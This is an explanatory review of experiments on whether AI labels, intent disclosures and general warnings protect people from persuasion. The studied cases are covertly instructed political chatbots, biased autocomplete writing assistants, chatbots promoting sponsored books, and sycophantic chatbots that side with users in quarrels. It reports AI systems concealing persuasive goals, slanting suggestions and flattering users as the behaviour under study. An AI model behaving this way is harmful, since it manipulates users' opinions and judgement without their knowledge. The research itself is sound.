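Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran the clearest of these experiments, with 1,500 British adults, in the last week of July 2026. They chose 60 policy proposals from earlier research, all ones on which chatbots had proved persuasive, because a notice can only reduce persuasion that occurs. Each participant received one proposal at random and discussed it for two to six rounds with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Its instructions were to lead with facts and research findings the user was unlikely to know, anticipate objections, and not reveal its goal.

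A third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge, followed by a banner that stayed above and below the chat. The rest saw the same card with the intent disclosure added, and their banner repeated the disclosure's main point. Both groups had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds. The chatbot's server received no data on which notice each participant saw, so the chatbot could not adapt to it.

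| Notice | People | Average shift towards the policy (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 |
| AI identity label | 494 | 13.1 |
| Label and intent disclosure | 497 | 6.3 |

After adjustment for starting attitudes, people who read the intent disclosure moved 6.8 points less than people who saw no notice (interval 4.4 to 9.2), an effect size of 0.25. That difference is about 54 per cent of the unwarned shift (interval roughly 35 to 73 per cent). People who read the disclosure also moved 6.8 points less than people who saw only the label.

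The disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.2 points on the half of the policies that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expected to be less persuadable, and by 7.6 points on the other half. It also seemed to help on each of the 60 policies individually, but this is weaker evidence because the statistical model pulled each policy's estimate towards the overall average.

The identity label probably failed because it contained nothing new. Of those who saw no notice, 98 per cent knew afterwards that they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30 per cent wrongly remembered seeing a label. The intent disclosure contained new information, but only 79 per cent of the people who saw it could recall it at the end. If it had no effect on the rest, its effect on those who recalled it was about 8.6 points.

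### What people did with the information

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr based their prediction on the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. In this model, people learn how advertisers and salespeople work, and they interpret a remark differently once they recognise it as a tactic. A shop assistant's compliment about a coat counts for less when the customer remembers that the assistant earns a commission. A disclosure should therefore protect people when it reveals an intent they had not recognised, but add little when the intent is already obvious.

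Under the model, a disclosure can still fail. A customer who discounts a salesperson's compliment, for example, may still think the coat fits. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which concerns chatbots that adapt to signals from the user's body, notes that a disclosure may change how people see a message and its source without changing their response to the argument.

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, both changed. The table compares people who read the intent disclosure with people who saw only the identity label.

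| Outcome | Scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion knowledge | 1 to 7 | +0.71 |
| Counterarguing | 1 to 7 | +0.49 |
| Belief that the chatbot tried to manipulate them | 1 to 7 | +0.62 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot | 0 to 100 | −5.0 |
| Anger during the chat | 1 to 7 | +0.13 (not significant) |
| Acceptability of the campaign's methods | 1 to 7 | −0.34 |
| Support for penalising organisations that use them | 1 to 7 | +0.35 |

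Anger stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group. One would expect more anger if reactance were the main cause of the resistance. The increase in counterarguing better fits the view that a warning makes people look for objections.

The chat transcripts give some support to what people reported about their own thinking. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr searched them for phrases of open disagreement, such as "not convinced". They found at least one in the messages of 15.5 per cent of people who had read the disclosure, compared with 7.1 per cent of people who had seen no notice. People who had read the disclosure also wrote slightly more messages (3.4 against 3.0), so they did not protect themselves by ending the chat early.

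Even so, the experiment can't show that counterarguing caused the resistance. People answered questions about counterarguing after restating their attitudes, so someone who noticed that her view had hardly changed may have concluded that she must have been arguing in her head.

The rise in persuasion knowledge also looks small next to the fall in persuasion. Without any notice, people averaged about 4.6 on the seven-point scale, already above its midpoint, which is not surprising because everyone knew that a campaign for the policy had sent the chatbot. With the disclosure, they averaged 5.2. Perhaps timing made the difference. Unwarned people had a whole conversation to work out what the chatbot was doing before they answered, while people who had read the card knew from the first message and could discount each argument as it came. Or the order to conceal the goal may have put people on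 guard because it suggested bad faith. The card combined too many elements to tell which explanation is right.

An identity label did not hurt the campaign, but honestly disclosing the chatbot's instructions would lose it about half of its persuasive effect and some of its reputation. Campaigns therefore have good reason not to volunteer those instructions.

### A warning about chatbots in general

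Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested a warning that doesn't require knowing anything about the particular chatbot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports their two studies, which had 3,208 American participants. People in the warned groups read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they can have motives beyond giving accurate information, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. They also read that a model may select information to favour one side of an issue.

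In the first study, GPT-4.1 argued for or against denser housing, using either facts or emotional appeals. People then answered four questions about housing policy and chose whether $100 should go to an organisation that opposes gentrification or one that promotes zoning reform. In the second study, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions with each person, such as whether to raise the minimum wage or whether murderers should receive the death penalty. Both chatbots argued against the person's starting view, unless it was near the middle of the scale, in which case the chatbot was assigned a side at random.

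Some people in the second study also read a specific warning that this AI "was instructed to persuade you to AGREE" with the question they were about to discuss, or to disagree with it.

| Study | Warning | Reduction in movement (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing (1,992 people) | General | 1.81 | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| 15 political questions (1,216 people) | General | 3.23 | −0.04 to 6.51 |
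| 15 political questions | General and specific | 3.50 | 0.06 to 6.93 |

Telling people which way the chatbot would argue added only 0.27 points to the effect of a general warning, and the difference was not significant. One reason may be that the chatbot's direction was obvious as soon as it began to argue. But the study had too few people to show that the two warnings work equally well. Based on the reported test, the specific warning could have been about 3 points better or worse than the general one, a difference nearly as large as the effect of either warning.

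Trust in generative AI fell by 0.83 points out of 100 among people who had read a warning, with an interval from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69. That rules out a large loss of trust. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning affected political persuasion in particular, but it doesn't show that people became more discerning. Someone can still trust AI for recipes and spreadsheets but reject a correct statistic about rents from a chatbot she has just been warned about.

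A general warning does not always work. The one that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested had almost no effect on persuasion, though their figures are consistent with a reduction of up to about 17 per cent. It said that AI systems may show bias despite efforts to make them balanced, and advised people to treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". Orchinik and Rand's warning said that someone might have set the chatbot up to persuade. This may be the important difference, since only their warning told people about intent. But the topics also differed, because DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot was correcting mistakes rather than arguing one side of an open question.

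### A half or a quarter?

Orchinik and Rand's main result is that warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1 per cent (interval 36.8 to 59.5). When they pooled the same experiments in points, warnings reduced movement by 2.06 points (0.73 to 3.40), which is about 24 per cent of the 8.42 points that unwarned people moved on average.

The figures can differ because the average of several percentage reductions is not necessarily the percentage reduction in the average. Suppose researchers test a warning on two topics, with the same number of people for each.

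| | Topic A | Topic B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement without a warning | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| Movement with a warning | 12.8 | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Points removed | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Percentage removed | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The two percentages average 50, but people moved 9 points on average and the warning removed only 2.4 of those, or 27 per cent. Topic B's large percentage raises the average of the percentages, even though the chatbot persuaded people very little on that topic.

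Orchinik and Rand pooled 32 such percentages. Two came from the housing study, one for each style of argument, and 30 from the other study, one for each pairing of a warning with a question. They gave more weight to the more precise estimates, whereas the example counts them all equally. A percentage based on a small movement is very imprecise, so topics like B would have counted for less.

Weighting by precision can create a bias of its own, however. Suppose unwarned people moved 10 points on each of two topics, and every group's average has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 2 points. The warning appears to remove 80 per cent of the movement on one topic and none on the other. Under the usual formula, the standard errors of these two estimates are about 20 and 28 percentage points. The topic where the warning seemed to work therefore gets nearly twice the weight,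 and the pooled figure is 53 per cent instead of the 40 per cent that equal weighting would give.

But 24 per cent may be too low, because the 2.06 and the 8.42 come from separate calculations that may weight the two studies differently. Suppose a warning halves persuasion in both a large study, from 4 points to 2, and a small one, from 12 points to 6. Weighting the studies equally gives an average unwarned movement of 8 points. If the large study gets nine tenths of the weight in the pooled reduction, that reduction is 2.4 points. Dividing 2.4 by 8 gives 30 per cent, although the warning halved the movement in both studies. Something similar could have happened here, because unwarned movement varied so much that the interval around the 8.42 runs from 0.50 to 16.34.

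As in the experiment on economic misconceptions, some people would have given a milder answer the second time even without persuasion. If this drift accounted for 2 of the 8.42 points, the warning removed 2.06 of the 6.42 points due to persuasion, or 32 per cent.

These two studies are best read as showing that the warnings removed between a quarter and a half of the movement, or about 2 points in absolute terms. A percentage helps predict a warning's effect on a new topic only if warnings remove a similar share everywhere. Orchinik and Rand found no significant variation between their 32 percentages, but this is weak evidence that the share is similar, because the second study had only about 27 people for each combination of question and notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared the average movement of whole groups on one scale, so "about half" accurately describes their experiment.

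### Well-supported facts and sponsored books

All three of those experiments concerned political questions on which reasonable people disagree. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied conversations in which GPT-4 argued against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed. Most participants read that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental" but were not told its goal. In this baseline group of 333, confidence in the theory fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. Another 132 people read the same text plus a sentence saying that the AI would try to persuade them their belief was not true. Their confidence fell by 9.1 points.

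After adjustment, the notice was associated with 1.8 points less persuasion, with a range from 6.1 points less to 2.5 points more. Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, so they may have missed a modest protective effect. But they estimated a 97 per cent or higher probability that at least half of the chatbot's effect remained despite the notice. Another 131 people expected a debate in which they and the AI would try to persuade each other, and their confidence fell by 11.9 points.

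These people knew that the chatbot wanted to change their minds but had no particular reason to doubt its evidence. The added sentence didn't mention selective facts or hidden instructions, and the text around it still called the AI neutral. Knowing that someone wants to persuade you is a reason to check their evidence, but specific, strong evidence may still persuade you. That could explain why telling people about a chatbot's intent weakened its arguments about housing density more than its arguments about whether the moon landing happened. Orchinik and Rand caution that their warnings may work differently on factual beliefs.

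Another test looked at people's choices instead of their stated opinions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people pick an e-book to receive after the study, with a chatbot's help. They randomly made one in five books "sponsored" and instructed the chatbot to promote those. Without a warning, 61.2 per cent of people chose a sponsored book. When people read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each sponsored book, 55.5 per cent did. The difference was not statistically significant.

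When the chatbot only listed the sponsored books first and described them neutrally, 26.8 per cent chose one. Active persuasion therefore added about 34 percentage points, and the warning removed 5.7 of them, or 17 per cent. Given the standard errors, the true reduction could be as large as about a third, but not a half. The comparison is weakened because the unwarned group took part in January and the warned group in February, so people were not assigned to the warning purely at random.

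The older research suggests why the warning did so little. In those studies, warnings protected people who had a view to defend, and few people have a settled opinion about a novel they have never heard of. People also have little reason to turn down a sponsored book that looks enjoyable. The chatbot could respond to the disclosure too, and it occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

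Whether a warning also weakens accurate persuasion seems to depend on what it implies about the chatbot. Telling people only that GPT-4 would try to persuade them did little to stop it from correcting conspiracy beliefs. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, a notice that ChatGPT leaned against the reader's party reduced the effect of its truthful corrections by about a quarter and slightly lowered people's general trust in AI chatbots.

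Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure also made people more resistant to persuasion that was mostly accurate. They used language models to check 12,681 of the chatbot's factual claims against the web and classified 95.7 per cent as accurate. People may still have been right to resist, because true facts can give only one side of a disputed policy. But the same resistance would do harm if a health service's chatbot were answering an unfounded fear about a vaccine. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge this tradeoff for governments that want to use chatbots to inform people. A general warning could make the tradeoff worse, since it casts the same suspicion on honest and manipulative chatbots. None of these experiments tested the same warning with both kinds of chatbot.

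### From the experiment to an ordinary chat

The protection in these studies may partly reflect how people wanted to appear. When people have just read that a chatbot will try to change their opinion, and then answer the same questions about that opinion again, they may report less change than they feel. They may not want to look gullible, or they may guess that the researchers expect them to resist.

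There is some evidence that warned people don't report less change just to avoid seeming easily led. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) describes a test by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people a study's hypothesis did not change its results. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, people who learned that the AI wanted to persuade them and then gave their ratings again reported nearly as much change as people who had not learned it. But Mummolo and Peterson tested whether people try to please researchers, which is different from not wanting to seem easily led. The smaller effect on the choice of a book, where people had something to gain from choosing well, is some reason to suspect that questionnaires overstate the protection. The $100 donation in the housing study was closer to a real decision than an opinion is, but Orchinik and Rand averaged it with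 four other answers, so their main result doesn't show the effect on the donation alone.

Timing also favoured the warnings. People read them moments before discussing a political question they had just answered, and they had nothing else to do. They had the time and motive to prepare objections, which busy people in older experiments had lacked. Ordinary users may read a notice weeks before it matters. In Velez and colleagues' field experiment, people used the chatbot for four weeks before it began to argue for anything. Warnings failed to stop a biased writing assistant from shifting people's opinions while they were concentrating on their own sentences and no one appeared to be arguing with them.

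Each participant saw the warning in only one session. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think its effect may weaken as people get used to it. This is especially likely with a general warning, which would have to appear above every conversation, including the many in which the AI is only fixing a formula or suggesting a recipe. Users would learn that they can ignore it. Repeated warnings might instead build a habit of asking for the other side of an argument, but neither study could show which would happen.

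An intent disclosure also depends on the honesty of whoever writes it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose their chatbot's instructions and copied them onto the card. A company could describe the same instructions as "providing information about social policy", and such a reassuring notice might leave users less guarded than no notice at all. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures of purpose should be legally binding and open to audit. They suggest as a model the EU's rules on political advertising, which do not cover chatbots but require advertisements to name their sponsor and, if they use personal data to choose their audience, to explain how.

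A general warning avoids this problem, because anyone can issue it. It may be the only warning available to the woman whose assistant slips in a remark about basic income, since the company doesn't want to publish its instructions. But Orchinik and Rand's participants could tell what to apply the warning to, because the chatbot argued openly about a single question. The woman would have to work out for herself that she should question the sentence about her rent, which came during an hour of sound advice about courses and fees.

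## Why did warnings not stop a biased writing assistant from shifting opinions?

When researchers warned people that a writing assistant was biased, their opinions shifted anyway. The assistant only finished their sentences, so it gave them no explicit argument to counter, as a chatbot arguing for a policy would. The most likely reason the warning didn't stop the shift is that the suggestions changed what people thought about as they wrote, and knowing about the bias could not undo that. But the warning seems to have been vague, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

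### What the writers saw

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and five colleagues published the two experiments in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes the set-up in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. People wrote a short essay on a disputed question in an application much like an ordinary word processor. As they typed, a phrase of about 24 words appeared, and they could add it to the essay by pressing the tab key. The researchers had set up the tool's language model to favour one side.

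Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who was asked whether the death penalty should be illegal and began "In my view". The tool continued that it should be, because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. This is a real argument, but it presents a disputed reading of the law as settled. The US Supreme Court has held since 1976 that the death penalty does not in itself violate the amendment.

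| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Essay topic | Standardised testing in education | The death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
| Direction of the suggestions | In favour of testing | Liberal or conservative, depending on the topic |
| When people gave their opinion | After writing | Weeks before writing, and again afterwards |
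| Comparison groups | No tool; a list of the AI's arguments to read before writing | No tool; tool with a warning beforehand; tool with a debriefing afterwards |

People who used the biased tool ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a 1-to-5 scale than people who wrote without it. That would be 11 or 12 points on a 0-to-100 scale, about as far as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot moved people who had seen no notice, though the topics and questions were different. In the second experiment, people who used the tool moved towards its side from the opinions they had given weeks earlier, while people who wrote alone did not.

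*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reported an earlier experiment by the same group, which found the effect with GPT-3 and 1,506 people writing about whether social media is good for society. Afterwards, 45 per cent of those whose tool praised social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. A tool that criticised social media shifted opinions the other way by a similar amount (*d* = 0.19, against 0.22 for the tool that praised it).

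Few people noticed the slant or its effect on them. In the 2026 experiments, about three quarters of those who used the tool called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking or their arguments. Because the question combined two judgements, someone who saw the slant but found the suggestions reasonable might still have agreed. In 2023, only 10 per cent of people judged the suggestions unbalanced when the tool argued for what they already thought, compared with 30 per cent when it argued against their views.

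### The warning and the debriefing

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected a warning to help because few people in the first experiment had recognised the bias. In the second experiment, they warned some people before the writing task and debriefed others immediately after it.

Accounts of the warning differ, but none describes it as naming the side the tool would favour. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said they told people "to be careful" because the AI was going to be biased, or had been. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, which quotes this remark, describes a warning about misinformation. Science News compares the warning to the line under ChatGPT's text box about checking important information. If the warning didn't name a side, it was closer to the general statement about AI bias that had almost no effect in DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot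 experiment than to the disclosure of intent that halved persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's.

Neither the warning nor the debriefing reliably reduced the shift. Naaman said "Nothing helped," and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that neither had made "any dent" in it. Williams-Ceci also said that telling people about the bias "didn't reliably reduce" the influence. This second description is safer, because a study can find no significant reduction even when there was a partial one.

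A rough calculation suggests that the experiment could have missed a real reduction in the shift. Suppose the 1,097 participants were split evenly into four groups of about 274, and that people's shifts had a standard deviation of 1 point. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between two groups would then extend about 0.17 points either side of the estimate. If the measured shift were 0.45 points in both the warned and unwarned groups, that interval would still include a reduction of 37 per cent. A warning that truly halved the shift would have given a significant result about three times in four, but one that cut it by a quarter would have done so only about one time in four.

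Under these assumptions, the experiment is good evidence that the warnings didn't protect people strongly, and fairly good evidence that they didn't halve the shift in opinions. It doesn't rule out a reduction of about a quarter, like the one DiGiuseppe and Robison detected with nearly twice as many participants.

The debriefing's failure is harder to explain than the warning's. People who learned of the bias only after writing were no longer busy with the essay and could have adjusted their answers. In the sleeper-effect experiments, a note saying that an article was false lowered people's agreement with it at first, even when the note came after the article. Apparently people find it harder to discount an essay they wrote themselves. That debriefing can fail also matters for research ethics, because researchers who mislead participants rely on it to undo any harm.

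### Persuading oneself by writing

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people can talk themselves into a view. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) summarises two studies in which Irving Janis and Bert King had people improvise a speech for a position they disagreed with. The speakers moved further towards that position than people who only heard the speech or read out a prepared one. Janis and King thought the speakers had convinced themselves by rehearsing the case and thinking up new arguments for it.

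Festinger and Carlsmith offered another explanation: cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of believing one thing and having said another. They had students spend an hour on deliberately dull work, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time, then paid some of them to tell the next student that it had been enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, students paid one dollar later rated the work at 1.35, compared with −0.05 for those paid twenty dollars and −0.45 for those who had told no lie. Twenty dollars was reason enough to lie, but students paid only one dollar had little excuse and could ease their discomfort by deciding that the work had been interesting.

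Each group had only 20 students, and a much larger test supports only part of the theory. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024), 39 laboratories had 4,898 people write either an essay against their own opinion or a neutral one. Arguing against their own opinion did change people's attitudes. But stressing that they were free to refuse made no significant difference, although the theory predicts more dissonance when people choose to write the essay.

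The failed warnings are another reason to doubt that dissonance explains the writing tool's effect. Someone who learns that the tool was biased has an excuse for what she wrote, much like the student paid twenty dollars, so if dissonance caused the shift, a warning or debriefing should have reduced it. The related theory of self-perception, which holds that people infer their opinions from their own behaviour, predicts the same reduction unless writers still believe they chose every word freely. Janis and King's account fits the failed warnings better, because a person who has thought of good reasons for a policy still has them after she learns what prompted them.

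The comparison with the list of arguments partly supports self-persuasion as an explanation. People who saw the AI's arguments as suggestions while writing changed their opinions more than people who read them in a list beforehand, so the information alone does not account for the whole effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues say the difference arose because the tool led people to put biased viewpoints into their own writing. However, people who read the list also wrote an essay afterwards. They saw the arguments only once, before they started, while the suggestions appeared repeatedly and continued what the writer had just typed. Repetition or timing could have caused some of the difference.

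About 30 per cent of the people who used the tool in the first experiment accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. This rules out the simplest explanation, that people come to believe the words they adopt. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the tool accepted less of its text, so those who accepted nothing probably began further from the tool's side than average. That makes their shift more convincing, because they still finished closer to the tool's side than people who had written alone.

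### Which ideas come to mind

Someone can ignore a suggested sentence and still write about its subject. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked for this in two ways. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased tool, replaying each session and pausing to ask what the writer had been thinking. They also sorted the suggestions and essays from 1,291 sessions of the 2023 experiment into 20 topics, such as loneliness, addiction and staying in touch with friends.

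Several interviewees had changed direction because of a suggestion. One said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted one critical suggestion after another, because "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong!" A third disliked the tool's cheerful tone and wrote against it, but their objections were still about the subject the tool had suggested.

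The essays show the same pattern. The odds that a writer mentioned a topic were about four times as high when at least one suggestion had touched on it. Counting only text that writers typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Each suggestion on a topic was associated with about two extra words of the writer's own on that topic.

These figures probably exaggerate the tool's influence, because it based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed. Someone who had begun a sentence about addiction was likely to get a suggestion about addiction. The comparison between groups avoids this problem because Jakesch and colleagues assigned people to the two tools at random. People with the critical tool wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the favourable tool wrote more about global connections, friends and family. Both groups covered a narrower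 range of ideas than people who wrote alone.

An older experiment shows that people's opinions can shift before they write anything. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, told 50 students that they would write in support of either a general or a career-oriented college education. The instructions said that the side had been "assigned, arbitrarily". The students judged whether ten arguments, some for each side, were valid, and then gave their own opinion. The experiment ended there, and they never wrote the essays.

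Students who expected to defend their own view accepted the arguments for it and rejected those against it, while those who expected to argue the other side accepted about as many arguments from each. Their opinions also moved. Among students who had favoured a general education, those assigned to argue for a specialised one finished 3.3 points closer to it, on a 20-point scale, than those assigned to defend their own view. Among students who had favoured a specialised education, the corresponding difference was 1.0 point. The groups had only 10 to 15 students each, so these numbers are rough.

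The students in Greenwald's experiment knew that the experimenter had assigned their side arbitrarily, but their opinions still shifted. Nobody had warned them about being influenced, so the experiment did not test forewarning. But it suggests that knowing why you are considering a particular set of reasons does little to stop you from finding some of them good.

If suggestions work by bringing some ideas to mind and crowding out others, both notices were poorly suited to preventing the shift. A person who knows that the tool is biased can look harder at the claim about the Eighth Amendment, but she can't learn from a warning, or from a debriefing after the essay is finished, which points she would have made without the tool. This explanation fits the shift among people who accepted no suggestions, the weaker effect of the list, and the failure of both notices. It is still an inference, because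 Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not design their experiments to separate the possible mechanisms.

### Too busy to object?

In the older experiments, a distracting task between a warning and a message removed the warning's effect. Writing with a tool might do the same, because it takes concentration. In the sessions that Bhat and colleagues analysed, people with a tool spent about 250 seconds on their essays and had a suggestion on the screen for about 110 of them. By a cautious estimate, they spent at least 37 to 42 seconds just weighing up suggestions. One interviewee said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading."

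Participants did check the suggestions, repeatedly describing how they asked themselves whether they agreed. Some kept a sentence simply because it didn't contradict anything they had planned to say. This kind of checking catches statements a person thinks are false, but it lets through a series of true statements that all favor one side. Some participants also checked less carefully as they went on. One read every suggestion in full until about the fourth sentence, then began pressing tab to accept suggestions before reading to the end.

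There is some evidence against the idea that composing an argument stops people from objecting to it. Little (1972), in *Counterargumentation Inhibition as a Mediator of the Role-Playing--Attitude-Change Relationship*, tested this in two experiments in which people improvised a speech or a letter against their own view. Improvising tended to produce more counterarguing. However, the participants knew they were arguing for a side they rejected, which would have reminded them of the objections. Someone who thinks she is writing down her own opinion has less reason to look for objections.

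In the 2023 experiment, the tool moved the opinions in people's essays by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1 when they finished in under 160 seconds, but by only 0.20 when they took four to six minutes. People chose their own pace, so the fast writers may have cared less about the subject. The slower writers had ample time for the five sentences the task required, but the tool still shifted the opinions in their essays.

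The main problem with this explanation is that the shift remained after the debriefing, when people had stopped writing and had attention to spare for objections. Lack of attention may explain why the warning failed during the task, but something else must have kept the shift in place afterwards.

### Whose words are they?

People may have seen no reason to correct for the tool's influence because they considered the essay their own. Nearly everyone Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control because they could reject a suggestion or change it later. One denied being influenced, explaining that "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Another noticed drifting from a neutral position but was comfortable with it because they could always change the text back.

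Editing strengthened that feeling. People shortened a suggestion, swapped "however" for "but", or added a story from their own lives, and usually kept its main idea. One writer was unsure whether the benefits of social media outweighed the harms, so they deleted "overall" from the sentence "overall, social media is good for society". This made the claim more cautious, but it still came from the tool. The writer then felt a need to explain why it was true and wrote about a personal experience that supported it.

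A warning tells people to be careful about what someone else says. Once a person has put the tool's idea in her own words and supported it with her own example, it no longer looks like someone else's. Greenwald lists a similar possible explanation for self-persuasion, that people accept arguments more readily when they believe they thought of them. That could explain why the debriefing failed, since it discredited the tool but not the essay.

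The evidence for this explanation is thinner than the evidence for the effect on ideas. It comes mainly from what 19 people said about their own thinking, none of whom had been warned. People who accepted no text can't have mistaken the tool's sentences for their own, though they may have forgotten where an idea came from. A researcher could test the explanation by keeping accepted words in a different colour until the essay is finished. If a sense of ownership matters, people who can still see which words came from the tool should change their opinions less, or at least benefit more from a debriefing.

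### From a suggestion to a paragraph

Suppose the woman who is losing work to software opens her writing tool to finish the letter to her local newspaper. She sees a notice that its suggestions may be biased. She wants to argue that employers who replace staff with software should pay to retrain them. She types "What people in my position need is" and stops to find the right words.

After a second or two the tool suggests "a guaranteed income, so that we can retrain for new work without worrying about how to pay the rent while we study". If she had already written down her point about employers, she could compare the two. But she had only half formed it, so even if she refuses the suggestion, she has read it before working out her own point.

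She remembers the notice and asks herself whether the sentence is true. It is, as far as she can tell, because rent really is what worries her about studying. The useful question would have been what she was about to say before the tool interrupted, and the notice gave her no reason to ask it. She accepts the suggestion, makes it more cautious, cuts a few words, and carries on:

> People in my position need some kind of guaranteed income, so that we can retrain without worrying about the rent. I have found a nursing course that starts in September, but it would leave me without wages for a year. My neighbour dropped out of hers for the same reason.

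Only 12 of these 52 words came from the tool. That share is typical, since half the people who used a tool in the 2023 experiment took about a quarter of their text or less from it. She wrote the rest, and all of it is true. But she now uses her nursing course and her neighbour to argue for a basic income, and no longer mentions employers, though both examples would have fit equally well in a letter about them.

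If she had been firmly against a basic income, she could have deleted the suggestion and written that taxpayers can't afford one. The tool might well have kept suggesting arguments in favor. Jakesch and colleagues noticed that their model's suggestions began to match the views of writers who argued strongly for the other side, so they inserted a hidden instruction before each writer's latest sentence to restore the intended slant. Her letter would also still have been about basic income, the subject the tool had suggested.

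Now suppose that after she has finished, she sees a message that the tool favours a basic income. She rereads the paragraph for something to take back. She could remove the first sentence, but her reasons for agreeing with it are facts about her own life, and they are still true. To correct her opinion, she would have to work out what she would have thought without the tool, and she has no record of that. Naaman avoids this problem by writing down a few thoughts before asking an AI for help. If she had done the same, she would have a note about employers to compare with the letter.

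## Why do warnings about flattering chatbots change trust but not judgement?

Warnings about flattery make people trust a chatbot less and see it as less objective, but change their conclusions little, if at all. Unlike a biased writing tool, which introduces new ideas, a flattering chatbot mostly approves of ideas people already have. The main reason is probably that a warning gives people grounds to doubt the chatbot but not themselves. The main experiment on such warnings could still have missed a modest benefit.

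### What flattery does to a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed what the person had done, and the other disapproved.

People who had talked to the approving version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale (interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship by apologising, making amends or changing their behaviour (interval 0.22 to 0.75). In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply about it, and the effects on how much they felt in the right were larger, at 2.07 and 1.55 points.

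The approving chatbot was no more sycophantic than leading commercial models. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all the writers of these posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases on average.

Part of the influence may come from omission, since the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider that person's point of view. When participants wrote to that person, 50 per cent of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the rest.

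These figures compare an approving chatbot with a critical one, so part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people feel more in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because they found that people often took neutral replies as implied approval.

### Three banners

Ibrahim and colleagues used almost the same procedure to test warning labels. They had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute for eight turns with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". One group saw no banner. The others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The first identified the chatbot as an AI, the second warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third added to that warning a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

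The table shows how each banner changed people's answers, in standard deviations. A helpful banner would reduce people's sense of being in the right and increase their willingness to repair.

| Banner | Moral trust | Perceived objectivity | Feeling in the right (95% interval) | Willingness to repair (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI identity | not significant | not significant | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
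| Flattery | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Flattery and its harms | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Both warnings about flattery lowered moral trust, meaning belief in the chatbot's integrity, and made people less inclined to use the chatbot again. The identity banner had no detectable effect on any measured outcome, much like the AI labels on political messages.

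Only two of the six intervals for judgement clearly rule out an improvement of 0.15, the threshold that Ibrahim and colleagues had set in advance. Three extend beyond it, and one reaches it exactly. The results for the warnings about flattery are therefore mostly inconclusive under the study's own rule. Ibrahim and colleagues accurately report in their abstract that the labels did "not reliably reduce" the chatbot's influence, but their title makes a stronger claim.

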